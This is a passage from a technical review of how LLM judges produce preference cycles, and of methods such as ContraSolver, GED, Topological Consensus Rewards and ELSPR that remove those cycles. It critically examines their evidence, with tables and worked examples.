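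To summarise the weights, the researchers calculated an effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. A split of 90% and 10% gives about 1.4. The table shows this number for each model and task, followed in brackets by the median excess deficit from the eight fixed combinations of wording and order. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge properly.

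| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 4.08 (0.021) | 1.64* (0.024) | 2.99 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 1.99 (0.019) | 2.00 (0.012) | 2.18 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.041) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 1.00 (0.031) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 1.00 (0.077) | 3.49* (0.058) | 4.86 (0.063) |
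| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 4.48 (0.055) | 1.88 (0.038) | 3.03 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 2.97* (not listed) | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.11 (0.0002) |

On the car dilemmas, some of the components have a recognisable meaning. Gemma 4's single ordering favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human choices on the same dilemmas gave an effective number of components of 2.57, and we would expect several orderings because the data come from many people. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ordering, while the second, with 26%, favours doctors and executives. Gemma 3's two components match neither of these.

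On the factual tasks, the components look more like conflicting beliefs than values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in the component with the most weight. Cities have only one correct order by population, so at least some of these orderings are wrong.

The high counts may be less reliable. The mixture allows at most five components, and DeepSeek-R1 on the dilemmas and OLMo 3 on the cities almost reach this limit. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four true components well, but five less well. It also failed when coin tosses dominated.

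Chawla and colleagues then tested whether the mixture predicts choices better, by fitting it to four fifths of the pairs and predicting the rest. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ordering, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for the jokes and cities. They explain the small gains by the models being close to having a single ordering on these two tasks. But they also found several components in five of the seven models on jokes and in four on cities. If those components do not improve predictions, they may not correspond to anything real.

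### When one ordering fits best but the test still fails

For eight combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one component, but the choices still failed the test for one noisy ordering. Several orderings therefore cannot be the only cause of the violations. The clearest case is OLMo 3 on half-lives, where the excess deficit of 0.077 is the largest of any model on that task. Across all tasks, the excess averages 0.033 for these eight combinations and 0.043 for those with at least 1.5 effective components.

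Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives fall back on a single uninformative ranking. This could explain why OLMo 3 has one component, but not why its choices fail the test, because choices based on an uninformative ranking with independent noise would pass.

A model may be less certain about some items than about others. Suppose it is sure that isotope B outlasts isotope C, and guesses that A outlasts both but has only a vague idea of A's half-life. It might then prefer B to C almost every time, A to B 57% of the time and A to C 63% of the time. These choices fit the single order A, B, C and contain no cycle, but the shortfall is about 0.37. The test rejects them because it assumes equal noise for every item.

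The paper names two other possible causes but does not test them. The noise may be correlated, for example if the same misunderstanding affects the model's judgments of several isotopes. Or the model may compare items on several attributes and weight those attributes differently from pair to pair, like Tversky's employer, who considered experience only when test scores were close.

This last possibility differs from a mixture, in which the choice of standard does not depend on the pair. If the pair determines the standard, a cycle can be completely stable. For example, a judge could prefer A to B, B to D and D to A 90% of the time each. No mixture of orderings can produce this, because the three probabilities add up to 2.7 and a mixture allows at most 2. The same limit applies to groups of people and to the fitted mixtures, even with their coin tosses. Checking whether the models' choices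 exceed this limit would show whether a mixture could explain them.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orderings, and that no evidence beyond the choices has confirmed the components. They propose looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. For now, they use the mixture to describe how the models choose and do not claim that it describes a mechanism inside them.

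### Are most cycles random error?

Other researchers treat cycles as random error. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, assume the responses have a true acyclic preference graph, and a judge reverses each of its arrows with the same probability, independently of the others. If this probability is below one half, combining enough independent graphs recovers the true one. In their experiment, GPT-4o compared ten responses to each problem, and cycles appeared in 64% of the graphs for a set of coding problems and 38% for a set of maths problems.

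A little noise is enough to produce these percentages. In a strict order of ten responses, reversing the arrow between any two that are not neighbours creates a cycle, and 36 of the 45 pairs are not neighbours. Independent errors in about 3% of verdicts would therefore put a cycle in 64% of the graphs, and errors in 1.3% would put one in 38%.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that cycles come mainly from random errors rather than consistent biases. With four responses per prompt, they found cycles in 5.0% of samples judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. In their simulations, 85% of the arrows their method removed were errors, compared with about 20% of arrows chosen at random. But the simulations generated every error at random, so they could not test whether real cycles come from random errors.

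Their evidence from training is also weak. They reasoned that if cycles reflect uncertainty, reversing an arrow in a cycle should do more harm than deleting it. Models trained after reversals scored 51.0% on a benchmark and those trained after deletions scored 51.6%, but each result varied by about one point between runs. They also picked the arrow at random from the cycle in both cases, so reversing it would often be a mistake whatever had caused the cycle.

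Their results for different prompts are more informative. One prompt told the judge, Qwen3-32B, to find a winner whenever possible, and another used the same criteria but told it to declare a tie if in doubt. With the second prompt, cycles fell from 5.7% of samples to 2.3%. Some of this drop is automatic, since ties leave fewer preferences that can form cycles. But the drop also fits the idea that many cycles include a comparison the judge is unsure about.

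However, random error probably accounts for only a small part of this judge's mistakes. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability e, a triple is cyclic with probability e(1 − e). With the main prompt, Qwen3-32B was wrong in 14.3% of comparisons between a good response and a worse one. If all its mistakes were independent, about 12% of triples would be cyclic. Four responses form four triples, of which at most two can be cyclic, so at least about a quarter of the samples would contain a cycle. Only 6.7% did, and an independent error rate of 2% to 3.5% would be enough to produce that many. This calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that most of the mistakes were consistent with some ranking of the responses, as they would be if the judge favored longer responses.

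*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that cycles go together with errors. GPT-5 and a smaller open judge compared the answers of 20 models to benchmark questions and to paraphrases of those questions. The more short cycles a graph of these comparisons had, the further its ranking of the models tended to be from one based on human votes. This does not show that the errors were random, since a question that leads the judge to mix several standards could also produce both cycles and a ranking further from the human one.

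They also checked how well a Bradley–Terry model fitted the results in eight categories of question. Before any filtering, the fit for GPT-5 was probably wrong in two categories and possibly wrong in two more, while the fit for the other judge was possibly wrong in three. This supports a single ordering more than Chawla and colleagues' result does, but the check used average win rates between whole models, and cycles on single questions can cancel out in those averages.

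The assumption of equal, independent errors contradicts the findings of Chawla and colleagues, because such errors would produce choices that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence does not conflict, since the experiments used different material. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly sampled choices between jokes, people, cities and isotopes, while the papers that treat cycles as random error studied responses to prompts and assumed this cause without testing it. All seven models failed the test for strong stochastic transitivity on jokes, the items most like candidate responses, so the assumption is probably too simple for responses as well. Repeating the test with many samples per pair of responses would show whether it is.

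### Standards that change with the context

A model may also change its standard because the context has changed. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model's priorities as a graph whose nodes are values and instructions rather than responses. An arrow from one value to another means the model puts the first above the second in a given context. The model may put creativity above factual accuracy for a novelist and do the opposite for a researcher. They argue that the graph changes with the user, the conversation and the time, and can contain cycles.

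The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It also treats context-dependent priorities and cyclic priorities together, although they are separate problems. A model that reverses a priority when the context changes may still have acyclic priorities in each context. A cycle appears only if the priorities within a single context are cyclic, or if someone combines comparisons from several contexts in one graph, as with the academic adviser who taught in a different building each day.

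*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured such changes in ten models by comparing the values they ranked highly in an abstract assessment with those they favoured in concrete conflicts. Established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by generally gained priority, while more abstract concerns lost it. On average, 7.8 of the ten models agreed on whether a given value gained or lost priority, and all ten agreed on tradition and on benevolence. Random noise would not move so many models in the same direction.

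When a judge compares responses, the second response is part of the context and can change which quality the judge weighs most. The judge's standard may therefore change even when the experimenter keeps the prompt and instructions fixed.

### Three meanings of inconsistency

People often describe a cycle as internal inconsistency. The phrase can refer to at least three different faults, which call for different tests.

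| Kind of inconsistency | How it shows itself | What should remove its cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable verdicts | The judge answers the same question differently when asked again | More samples per pair |
| Verdicts driven by irrelevant features | The answer changes with the position, label or wording | Averaging over positions, labels and wordings |
| Several consistent standards | The cycle survives both of these changes | Making every comparison by one standard |

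A single model can show noise, position bias and several orderings at once, but only noise is random. A judge with a strong position bias may give the same answers every time. A judge with several standards may apply each of them correctly, and then it may be wrong to call any single verdict a mistake, because the error is in combining verdicts based on different standards.

Asking for one standard at a time does not remove every cycle. Gupta and Kumar's judges still produced some cycles when they compared summaries on a single quality, such as coherence. The judges may have applied that standard differently from one pair to the next, and some of the cycles were probably due to chance because each pair was queried only three times.

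## Removing cycles, and what that does to the model

If cycles come from mistakes, removing them should make a judge's verdicts more accurate, and training on the corrected verdicts might improve a model. Several groups have tried this, and their models usually improved. It is harder to show that removing the cycles caused the improvement, because the methods also change which prompts and comparisons a model learns from.

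### How ContraSolver removes cycles

Zhang and colleagues designed ContraSolver in 2024 to let a model train on its own verdicts. They collected ten responses to each prompt, varying the instructions to get a wider range. Some versions asked for poor work, including one that told the model it was "a bad summarizer" who should write "without thinking". They then removed duplicates, grouped similar responses and kept one from each group, so a preference graph could have fewer than ten nodes. The model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out arrows weaker than 0.51.

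The algorithm starts from a maximum spanning tree. This is the set of arrows with the largest total weight that connects all the responses without forming a loop, ignoring which way the arrows point. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the arrows from strongest to weakest and keeping each one that joins two responses with no connection yet. ContraSolver then alternates between two steps:

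- The reverse loop checks whether any remaining arrow would close a cycle with the arrows kept so far. It labels such an arrow "contradictory" and the other arrows in the cycle "heuristic".
- The forward loop goes through the arrows that are left, from strongest to weakest. It discards an arrow if the kept arrows already lead from its preferred response to the beaten one. It keeps the first arrow that adds something new, and the reverse loop then runs again.

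For the invented responses, the tree consists of A over E (0.90), B over E (0.85), D over E (0.78) and B over C (0.75). It leaves out A over B (0.82) because A and B are already connected through E. No other arrow closes a cycle with the tree, so the forward loop adds A over B and, in the next round, C over E (0.72). It then discards A over C (0.70), because the path from A through B to C already implies it, and adds B over D (0.65).

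A path now leads from A through B to D, so adding D over A (0.55) would close a cycle. The reverse loop labels D over A as contradictory and labels A over B and B over D as heuristic. The forward loop then adds the last arrow, C over D (0.60). Reversing D over A gives the order A, B, C, D, E.

### The same rule as a voting method

If no two arrows have the same weight, ContraSolver rejects the same arrows as Ranked Pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in the 1980s. Ranked Pairs goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. ContraSolver can follow a different order, because its tree can include a weak arrow before the algorithm has considered some stronger ones.

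Kruskal's algorithm adds an arrow to the tree only if no chain of stronger arrows already connects its two responses in either direction, so Ranked Pairs would not reject that arrow.

ContraSolver rejects an arrow exactly when stronger accepted arrows imply its opposite. It rejects an arrow outside the tree if that arrow would close a cycle with arrows it has kept. Any arrow the forward loop has already added is stronger than the rejected one, because the loop works from strongest to weakest. Any tree arrows in the cycle must be stronger too. If some were weaker, the weakest would join two responses that the rest of the cycle already connects through stronger arrows, so Kruskal's algorithm would have skipped it. The same reasoning shows that whenever ContraSolver discards an arrow as redundant, stronger arrows already imply it.

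Zhang and colleagues also prove that a contradictory arrow is weaker than the arrows that overrule it. In one lemma, however, they wrongly claim that such an arrow is weaker than every arrow in the tree. Suppose we add a response F that loses to each of the others with probability 0.52. The tree must include one of these arrows to reach F, and that arrow is weaker than D over A. The theorem is still true because it depends only on the arrows in the same cycle.

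They also prove that reversing the contradictory arrows leaves no cycles. Each reversed arrow points the same way as a path of accepted arrows, so it can't create a new cycle.

This rule sometimes reverses more arrows than necessary. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y with probability 0.60, Y to each of three other responses with probability 0.58, and each of those three to X with probability 0.57. ContraSolver keeps the arrow from X to Y and reverses the three arrows that point to X, although reversing only the arrow from X to Y would remove every cycle. If the probabilities are accurate and errors are independent, a single mistake about X and Y is about one and a half times as likely as mistakes in all three comparisons that ContraSolver reverses.

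### Training on the heuristic arrows

Zhang and colleagues trained the model with DPO on the heuristic arrows, which in the example are A over B and B over D. The model does not train on A over D, even though that is the algorithm's correction. DPO can still raise A's implicit reward above D's, because each response has a single implicit reward. If training puts A one point above B and B one point above D, then A is two points above D.

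Zhang and colleagues expected the training to also correct the model's verdict on A and D, which would happen only if the model uses the same standard for writing and judging.

A prompt whose graph has no cycle supplies no heuristic arrows, so the model does not train on it. Even in the example, the training data leave out A over E, the judge's most confident verdict. Zhang and colleagues wanted to correct inconsistencies instead of reinforcing what the model already does well. But arrows that belong to a cycle are less trustworthy than their weights indicate.

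For instance, consider only A, B and D. Suppose their true order is strict, the verdict probabilities are accurate when each pair is considered alone, and errors are independent. The three probabilities would then produce a cycle 32% of the time. A strict order rules out cycles, which changes the probability that each verdict is right.

| Verdict | Probability before ruling out cycles | Probability after |
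|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| B over D | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| D over A | 0.55 | 0.38 |

D over A is the most likely mistake, as ContraSolver assumes, but rejecting it would still be wrong 38% of the time. B over D, one of the two training pairs, is right only slightly more than half the time. Real verdict probabilities may be less accurate than this calculation assumes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scientifically validated the assumption that more confident preferences are more reliable.

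### Results for Llama and Vicuna

Zhang and colleagues experimented on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, two small models that are now old. They compared ContraSolver with training on the same number of random pairs and on the pairs with the most confident verdicts. AdvBench and SafeEdit test how often a model responds safely to requests for harmful content. In the review task, the model continued the opening words of a film review, and a classifier measured how often the result was positive.

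| Training pairs | Llama: AdvBench | Llama: SafeEdit | Llama: reviews | Vicuna: AdvBench | Vicuna: SafeEdit | Vicuna: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 56.7% | 52.7% | 7.9% | 13.8% | 60.2% |
| Random | 71.9% | 56.2% | 79.5% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 65.1% |
| Most confident | 86.0% | 63.0% | 80.3% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 66.5% |
| ContraSolver | 90.0% | 68.4% | 87.2% | 21.7% | 26.7% | 72.1% |

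ContraSolver had the highest score in every column, but the other methods often achieved much of the same gain. On AdvBench, ContraSolver raised Llama's score by 24 points, while training on the most confident pairs raised it by 20. For Vicuna, training on random pairs did almost as well as ContraSolver. ContraSolver's advantage was clearer on SafeEdit and the reviews, where it beat the next best method by about five to seven points.

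The safety scores came from searching the responses for set phrases, a method that usually counts a refusal as safe. Three students also checked responses to 100 AdvBench requests and judged 91% harmless after ContraSolver, compared with 86% after training on the most confident pairs. That difference could easily be chance. Neither test shows whether the trained model also refused more harmless requests.

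Zhang and colleagues then counted cycles again. The table shows the share of training prompts whose preference graph had a cycle.

| Training prompts | Llama: before | Llama: after | Vicuna: before | Vicuna: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEdit: harmful requests | 13.3% | 10.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Alpaca: instructions | 17.5% | 14.3% | 26.6% | 15.3% |
| IMDb: film reviews | 22.1% | 19.7% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
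| TL;DR: summaries of forum posts | 14.7% | 12.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

### Did having fewer cycles cause the gains?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing contradictions makes a model more consistent, and that this makes it more capable. Their results show that consistency and capability both improved after training, but not that one caused the other.

The second count used the training prompts and the same responses as before, so it does not show whether the model became more consistent about responses it had not trained on. The paper also does not report a second count for the models trained on random or confident pairs. If those models lost just as many cycles, the drop in cycles could not explain why ContraSolver did better.

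The size of the changes does not fit the explanation well either, because the model with the larger drop in cycles had the smaller gain in positive reviews. On film reviews, the share of prompts with a cycle fell by 2.4 points for Llama and 6.2 points for Vicuna, while the rate of positive reviews rose by 34.5 points for Llama and 11.9 points for Vicuna. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't settle the question.

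ContraSolver also trained Llama only on comparisons that came from cycles, which reduced the share of prompts with a cycle by between a ninth and just over a fifth, depending on the task. It would be surprising if such a small reduction caused most of a 24-point gain in safety.

One alternative explanation is that ContraSolver selects useful prompts. Prompts with a cycle may have responses that are close in quality, or may concern subjects on which the model has more to learn. The other methods used the same number of pairs, but those pairs could have come from different prompts. Training on random pairs from the prompts with cycles would show whether the choice of arrows also matters.

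Some cycles might also have disappeared because of how they were counted. If training moved some verdicts close to 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues again left out arrows below 0.51, some cycles would be missing an arrow and would no longer be counted. The model might then be no better at ranking the responses.

### Comparing results with and without removal

A better test keeps the prompts and verdicts the same and changes only whether the method removes cycles. Hu and colleagues ran such a test for choosing the best answer. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, and one or more judges compared them.

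Their method, GED, adds up the arrow weights from several judges. It then removes arrows with a small total weight until no cycle is left, and ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

| Judge | Average score without removal | Average score with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| The three small judges together | 54.87 | 56.05 |
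| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |

Removing cycles improved the score in every row. Combining the three small judges raised the score by about 2.5 points over their individual average, about twice the further gain from removing cycles. ContraSolver, which Hu and colleagues included for comparison, scored 54.11. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, about four fifths of the gain from removing cycles came from a single coding benchmark, but the gains for the combined judges were more evenly spread across benchmarks.

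The comparison may also favour removal because of how GED ranks answers. In the invented example, A, B, C and D can all reach one another, so counting reachable answers gives a four-way tie. GED breaks ties by label, which has nothing to do with quality. Removing the preference for D over A breaks the tie, and A can then reach four answers, B three, C two and D one. If Hu and colleagues kept this ranking step when they left the cycles in, part of the benefit of removal came from avoiding arbitrary tie-breaking. Ranking the answers by wins would make the comparison fairer, since it doesn't require removing any arrows.

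Hu and colleagues' proof that enough independent judges will recover the true order also indicates how many might be needed. For a strict order of n responses and an error rate of 0.5 − ε, the probability that N judges succeed is at least

1 − n(n − 1) exp(−Nε²/2).

With ten responses and an error rate of 20%, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success only with 167 or more judges. With three judges, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The method may work much better than the bound suggests, but more judges would not help if they all shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

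### Removing cycles from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to turn the verdicts into a reward for each response. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, proposed removing cycles before this step. They have since retitled the paper *Voting with the Graph* and renamed their method from Deconflicted Graph Rewards to Topological Consensus Rewards. Their measure of the share of prompts with a cycle, formerly Conflict Detection Rate, is now called Cycle Incidence Rate. The new version reports averages over five runs instead of the best score from any training step in two runs.

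The method removes as few arrows as it can, then gives each response a score equal to its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. Training then subtracts the prompt's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In the invented example, removing the preference for D over A changes the rewards as follows.

| Response | Wins minus losses: all arrows | Reward | Wins minus losses: D over A removed | Reward |
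|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.91 | 3 | 1.22 |
| B | 2 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.82 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| E | −4 | −1.83 | −4 | −1.63 |

The rewards have no cycles in both cases, because each response gets a single number. Removing the arrow only changes those numbers, here by separating A from B and C from D. If the graph has no cycles, the method changes nothing. Only 6.7% of graphs had a cycle in a test with the judge's main instructions. The share could be higher in training, where all the responses come from the same model.

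Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with Qwen3-32B as the judge, then tested it on a benchmark called Arena-Hard.

| How verdicts became rewards | Removes all cycles from the graph? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | No | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random arrow from each cycle | Yes | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random arrow from each cycle | Yes | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | No | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
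| Topological Consensus Rewards | Yes | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Deleting random arrows leaves a graph with no cycles, but this did no better than the plain win rate. So if removal helps, it must be because the method picks the right arrows to delete, not just because the graph has no cycles.

The evidence that choosing arrows carefully helps is also weak. The new method beat the win rate by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. With five runs per method, the difference falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance.

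The score for HodgeRank is a further reason for caution. HodgeRank chooses scores s that minimise

Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs, and Yᵢⱼ is 1 if i beats j, −1 if j beats i and 0 for a tie. If the judge has compared every pair and the scores add up to zero, the solution is each response's wins minus losses, divided by the number of responses. Without ties, this gives exactly the same rewards as the win rate once training has rescaled them. HodgeRank nevertheless scored 0.9 points higher. Unless the treatment of ties made a large difference, a gap of that size can arise between two runs of almost the same method.

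Liu and colleagues also tested their method with four sets of instructions for the judge, and it beat the win rate with all four, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This consistency is better evidence of a small benefit than any single comparison. But telling the judge to declare a tie when in doubt, instead of looking for a winner, is simpler and worked about as well. It raised the score for the win rate from 50.2 to 51.6, while removing cycles without this change raised it to 51.4.

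### Cleaning a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, so the small judge can learn the larger one's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these contradictions from the training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare pairs of responses from 14 models to AlpacaEval instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. If it picked a different winner in each order, they recorded a tie and drew arrows in both directions between the two responses.

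They then found the strongly connected components and ranked the responses in each by total wins. They kept only the verdicts that agreed with this ranking, about 80% of the data, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. To test the trained judge, they had it compare responses from seven other models and measured the share of responses in components of at least three responses, excluding components in which every pair tied.

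| Judge | Average share of responses in such components |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 81.5% |
| Trained on all the verdicts | 59.9% |
| Trained on a random 80% | 60.1% |
| Trained on the cleaned data | 46.7% |

The random sample had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from having less data. The table shows results for judges tested on the same collection of instructions they were trained on. When Yu and colleagues tested each judge on all five collections, cleaning still lowered the average from 64.3% to 50.5%. They therefore have better evidence than Zhang and colleagues that a judge can become more consistent on new material.

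These percentages are far higher than the rates of cyclic triples in other studies, mainly because of how they are measured. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses, tying each one with its neighbours and preferring the higher-ranked response in every other pair. The ties connect all seven in both directions, so they form one component and the measure is 100%, even though the judge's strict preferences contain no cycle.

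The improvement may therefore come partly from weaker position bias. Whenever Qwen2.5-Max picked different winners in the two orders, the cleaning removed at least one of its two verdicts, since at most one could agree with the final ranking. The small judge saw fewer examples of choices that depended on position. Removing only those examples would show how much of the improvement they explain. In a separate experiment that let the judge declare ties, cleaning lowered the average only from 78.5% to 75.1%, and the measure rose on one of the five collections.

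The judge became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. On a test of about 650 questions, its agreement with human choices rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of about four questions.

One can also avoid some contradictions without discarding data or training a new judge. TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders in which the two responses can be shown. Suppose a judge gives A a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing in one order, and 20% and 70% in the other. Picking a winner in each order gives each response one win, which counts as a tie. The totals favour a loss for A, 1.1 to 0.7, because the judge was more confident in the second order.

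### Correcting mistakes or deleting disagreement

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a check by human annotators to the conference version of *ELSPR*. The judge's verdicts agreed with people on 80.6% of the data that the method kept but only 51.2% of the data it discarded, so the discarded verdicts revealed little about what people prefer. Part of this difference is automatic, because when a judge changes its choice after the two responses are swapped and people prefer one of them, exactly one of its two verdicts is right.

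The annotators also agreed with each other less often on the discarded data, 34.4% of the time compared with 52.6%. This suggests many of those comparisons had no clear right answer. Removing them may still make sense if the aim is to train a judge on clear examples. But a judge that never sees disputed comparisons could learn to be confident where people disagree.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that their method may delete valid preferences if a cycle arises because responses have different strengths. Their results are consistent with this, since almost all of the benefit was on coding questions. The coding score rose from 49.0 with the win rate to 53.2 with cycles removed, while the writing score fell slightly, from 58.8 to 58.3. People can reasonably disagree about which story is better, whereas a program usually either works or doesn't. The evidence is only suggestive,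 because the drop for writing is within the normal variation between runs and HodgeRank scored 51.6 on coding without removing any cycles.

Deleting a real disagreement can change which response a model learns to write. In the earlier example, three groups make up 35%, 33% and 32% of the population, and majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The majority for Z over X is the smallest, so ContraSolver would reject that preference and train the model on X over Y and Y over Z. Z would then rank last, even though 65% of people prefer it to X. The Nash equilibrium for the same groups keeps all three responses and gives Z a share of 34%.

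Even when a right order exists, removing a cycle can make the verdicts less accurate. Suppose the right order of three responses is B, D, A. The invented judge is wrong about A over B but right about B over D and D over A. ContraSolver rejects D over A because it is the weakest preference. The corrected preferences then rank the responses A, B, D, which is consistent but gets only one of the three pairs right, while the judge's original verdicts got two.

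A judge that always prefers the longer response has no cycles, so none of these methods would correct it. They can find a mistake only if it conflicts with the judge's other verdicts. For this reason, Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges and checking whether the same pattern of cycles recurs across prompts. If a cycle persists through these checks and through repeated comparisons in both orders, it is unlikely to be due to random error, and deleting its weakest arrow may remove a preference that people actually hold.
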